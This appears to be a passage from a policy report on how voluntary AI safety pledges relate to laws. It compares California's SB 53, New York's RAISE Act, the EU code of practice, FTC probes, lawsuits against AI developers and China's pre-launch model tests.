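SB 53 still might not require the imaginary developer from earlier sections to disclose its 12% success rate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which the model helps a human hacker probably doesn't count. Even if a risk counts, the developer could summarise the result without giving a figure.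 The developer may also redact trade secrets, although it must explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A violation is clear if the framework promises outside testers two weeks with each model and the company gives them three days, but much harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate" time. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

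The bill's maximum penalty was once $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final maximum, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. If releasing a model early is worth $50 million, a single fine won't deter the company, though several fines and the bad publicity might.

The requirement that frameworks describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" could help push developers to compete to be safer. If most developers began to report how often attacks succeed after ten attempts, a developer that didn't would have a harder time explaining why.

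### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a stricter bill in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. The new text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes almost the same publication duties as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

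New York is already preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Members of the public can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

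New York's legislators dropped a requirement for third-party audits from the bill that became the RAISE Act. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the state's financial regulator may consider additional publication requirements. The regulator could presumably require companies to report how many attempts their testers made and whether safeguards were on. That would do more to make test results comparable than any of the pledges has.

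Illinois has kept audits in its new law, which takes effect in 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, lists outside evaluation as mandatory under the Illinois law.

All three state laws could be short-lived. President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would set similar duties nationally and block state laws on AI development for three years.

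### The EU code of practice

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice explains in more detail how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

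Signatories promise to write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified people. They have to publish summaries of the framework and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a regulator may see test results that rivals never do.

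The EU's law covers more models than California's because its threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of California's. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above California's. These counts are rough because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised practice that became a duty | Publishing and following a safety framework | The same | Testing for and reducing severe risks; the code adds a framework |
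| What the public must be told about testing | Summaries of risk assessments and results by release | The same | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

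A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of up to €300 million, large enough to affect a decision about a release date.

### When a broken promise deceives consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even where no AI law applies. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

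The FTC can act most easily against specific promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer of them. The FTC would have a fairly easy case against a developer that advertised outside expert testing of every model before release and then sold one that no outsider had tested. It would have a harder case against a company that signed the 2023 White House commitments and published no red-team results, since few customers have read the commitments and the company could argue that publication would have been irresponsible. A promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate" is even harder to prove false.

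The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this description came from one unnamed source. Later that month, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

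None of the reported demands concerns a broken safety pledge. The FTC could still find one in its investigation by using marketing materials and records of safeguards to compare what a company told customers with what it did.

A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case is about a product rather than a pledge, but a win for the states would make companies more careful about any public statement on safety.

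### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. On that theory, a company could lose even if it had kept every pledge it had signed. A day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response.

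The nonprofits use the companies' candour about AI's risks as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

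This could discourage the kind of disclosure that pledges are meant to encourage. An executive who speaks openly about danger gives opponents more to quote than a rival who says nothing. Other laws limit how much a company can leave unsaid, though. Anthropic had to describe serious risks to investors before selling shares, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The effect is likely to be strongest on interviews and essays, which no law requires.

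### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies also face legal risk if they cooperate too closely. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

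American competition law prohibits rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, but generally lets each company decide for itself when to release a product and what to publish about it. Suppose developer A publishes its 12% failure rate, and developer B responds by cutting its own rate to 9%. Neither has promised the other anything, and customers get a safer product and more information. If A and B instead agree that neither will release a model before March, customers lose the chance to buy a better model sooner, and neither company has to worry that the other will release first. The companies might have a good safety reason, but they would have to defend the agreement in court.

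Public statements can fall between these cases. Anthropic's decision to delay its own model is one a company can make alone. A chief executive who announces "we will wait if our rivals wait" comes closer to inviting an agreement, even without a private meeting. Courts don't usually treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need more evidence than speeches calling for caution.

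The risk affects what companies ask of government. The Associated Press reported that Amodei wanted a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. For now, the law leaves companies fairly free to compete on safety but makes it riskier for them to agree on a pause, which favours pledges to publish results over pledges to pause together.

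### China's compulsory tests

China already has a binding check in the security assessment and registration that developers must complete before a public launch.

The technical standard behind the assessment sets numerical pass marks. In its 2024 version, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

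These marks are more precise than anything in the Commitment, but they mostly concern a model's output. The standard covers political content, discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields, but not dangerous capabilities. The rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a company doesn't have to register a model it uses only internally.

Singer's evidence gives some reason to expect the rules to expand. He traced the rules on algorithms and deepfakes to industry initiatives of 2019 and 2020. Those rules took effect in March 2022 and January 2023, roughly two to three years after the initiatives. If a similar gap follows the Chinese Commitment, new rules would take effect between now and the end of 2027.

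But SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that no Chinese rule yet required tests for dangerous capabilities. Two years is early by Singer's precedents, so this doesn't refute him. The larger difficulty is that the Commitment doesn't require such tests either, so the government could copy all six commitments into law and the tests would still be voluntary. The earlier rules also dealt with the spread of information, which the internet regulator already had strong reasons to control. Rules on dangerous capabilities might follow the same path, but two precedents on a different subject are weak evidence that they will.

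### Separating the pledge from the law

Once a law requires disclosure, researchers can no longer credit later improvements to a pledge alone. Suppose a company that signed the Seoul pledge reported tests for three dangerous abilities in 2024 and six in 2026. Researchers couldn't tell from the increase alone whether the company was keeping its promise, responding to a rival or complying with European and Californian law.

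The pledges' effects are therefore easiest to separate from those of the law between July 2023, when the first companies signed the White House commitments, and August 2025, when the EU's duties began. Even then, companies knew that laws were coming. For later years, more useful evidence comes from what companies publish beyond the legal minimum, such as full results where the law requires only a summary. Developers below the legal thresholds also provide useful evidence, although they may copy larger companies that are bound by the law.

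If companies now publish on time, the voluntary pledges may have contributed as well as the law, by giving legislators something to copy. California could require companies to follow their frameworks partly because several had already written them. A July 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis described model cards as voluntary and inconsistently published, so SB 53 made an existing but unreliable practice compulsory.

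### Do pledges prepare the way for laws or delay them?

The case that voluntary commitments make later legislation easier is quite strong. Legislators in both California and New York named voluntary frameworks in their findings as the practice they were building on. CSIS found that proposals close to what companies already did became law, while the strictest ones failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

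The same pattern can also mean that pledges limit what a law contains. Companies promised in Seoul not to release a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have made that a legal duty, but New York dropped that requirement. SB 53 enforces such a promise only if a company includes it in its own framework and keeps it there.

Some of the laws' requirements go beyond existing practice. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that no major developer was publishing risk assessments for models it used only internally. SB 53 now requires large developers to send summaries of such assessments to the state, normally every three months, though the state keeps them confidential.

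Signing a pledge doesn't stop a company from fighting a law on the same subject. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, only months after signing the Seoul Commitments, as the Carnegie Endowment recorded at the time. The governor vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A lighter replacement took effect about fifteen months later. Those who think pledges delay laws can cite this case, but it doesn't show that the pledge helped to defeat the bill, because the companies would probably have opposed it anyway.

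The federal government provides better evidence that voluntary promises delay regulation. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, the White House considered requiring companies to show that powerful models were safe before releasing them. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access, as CSIS recounts. The September accord added more promises. Trump already opposed strict regulation, so the promises may be a result of that opposition rather than a cause of delay. But they give him an answer when people ask what the government is doing about AI risk.

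Pledges seem to have affected what the laws contain more than whether they passed. California took about two years to make a common promise a legal duty, which is fairly quick for legislation but long enough for developers to release several generations of models.
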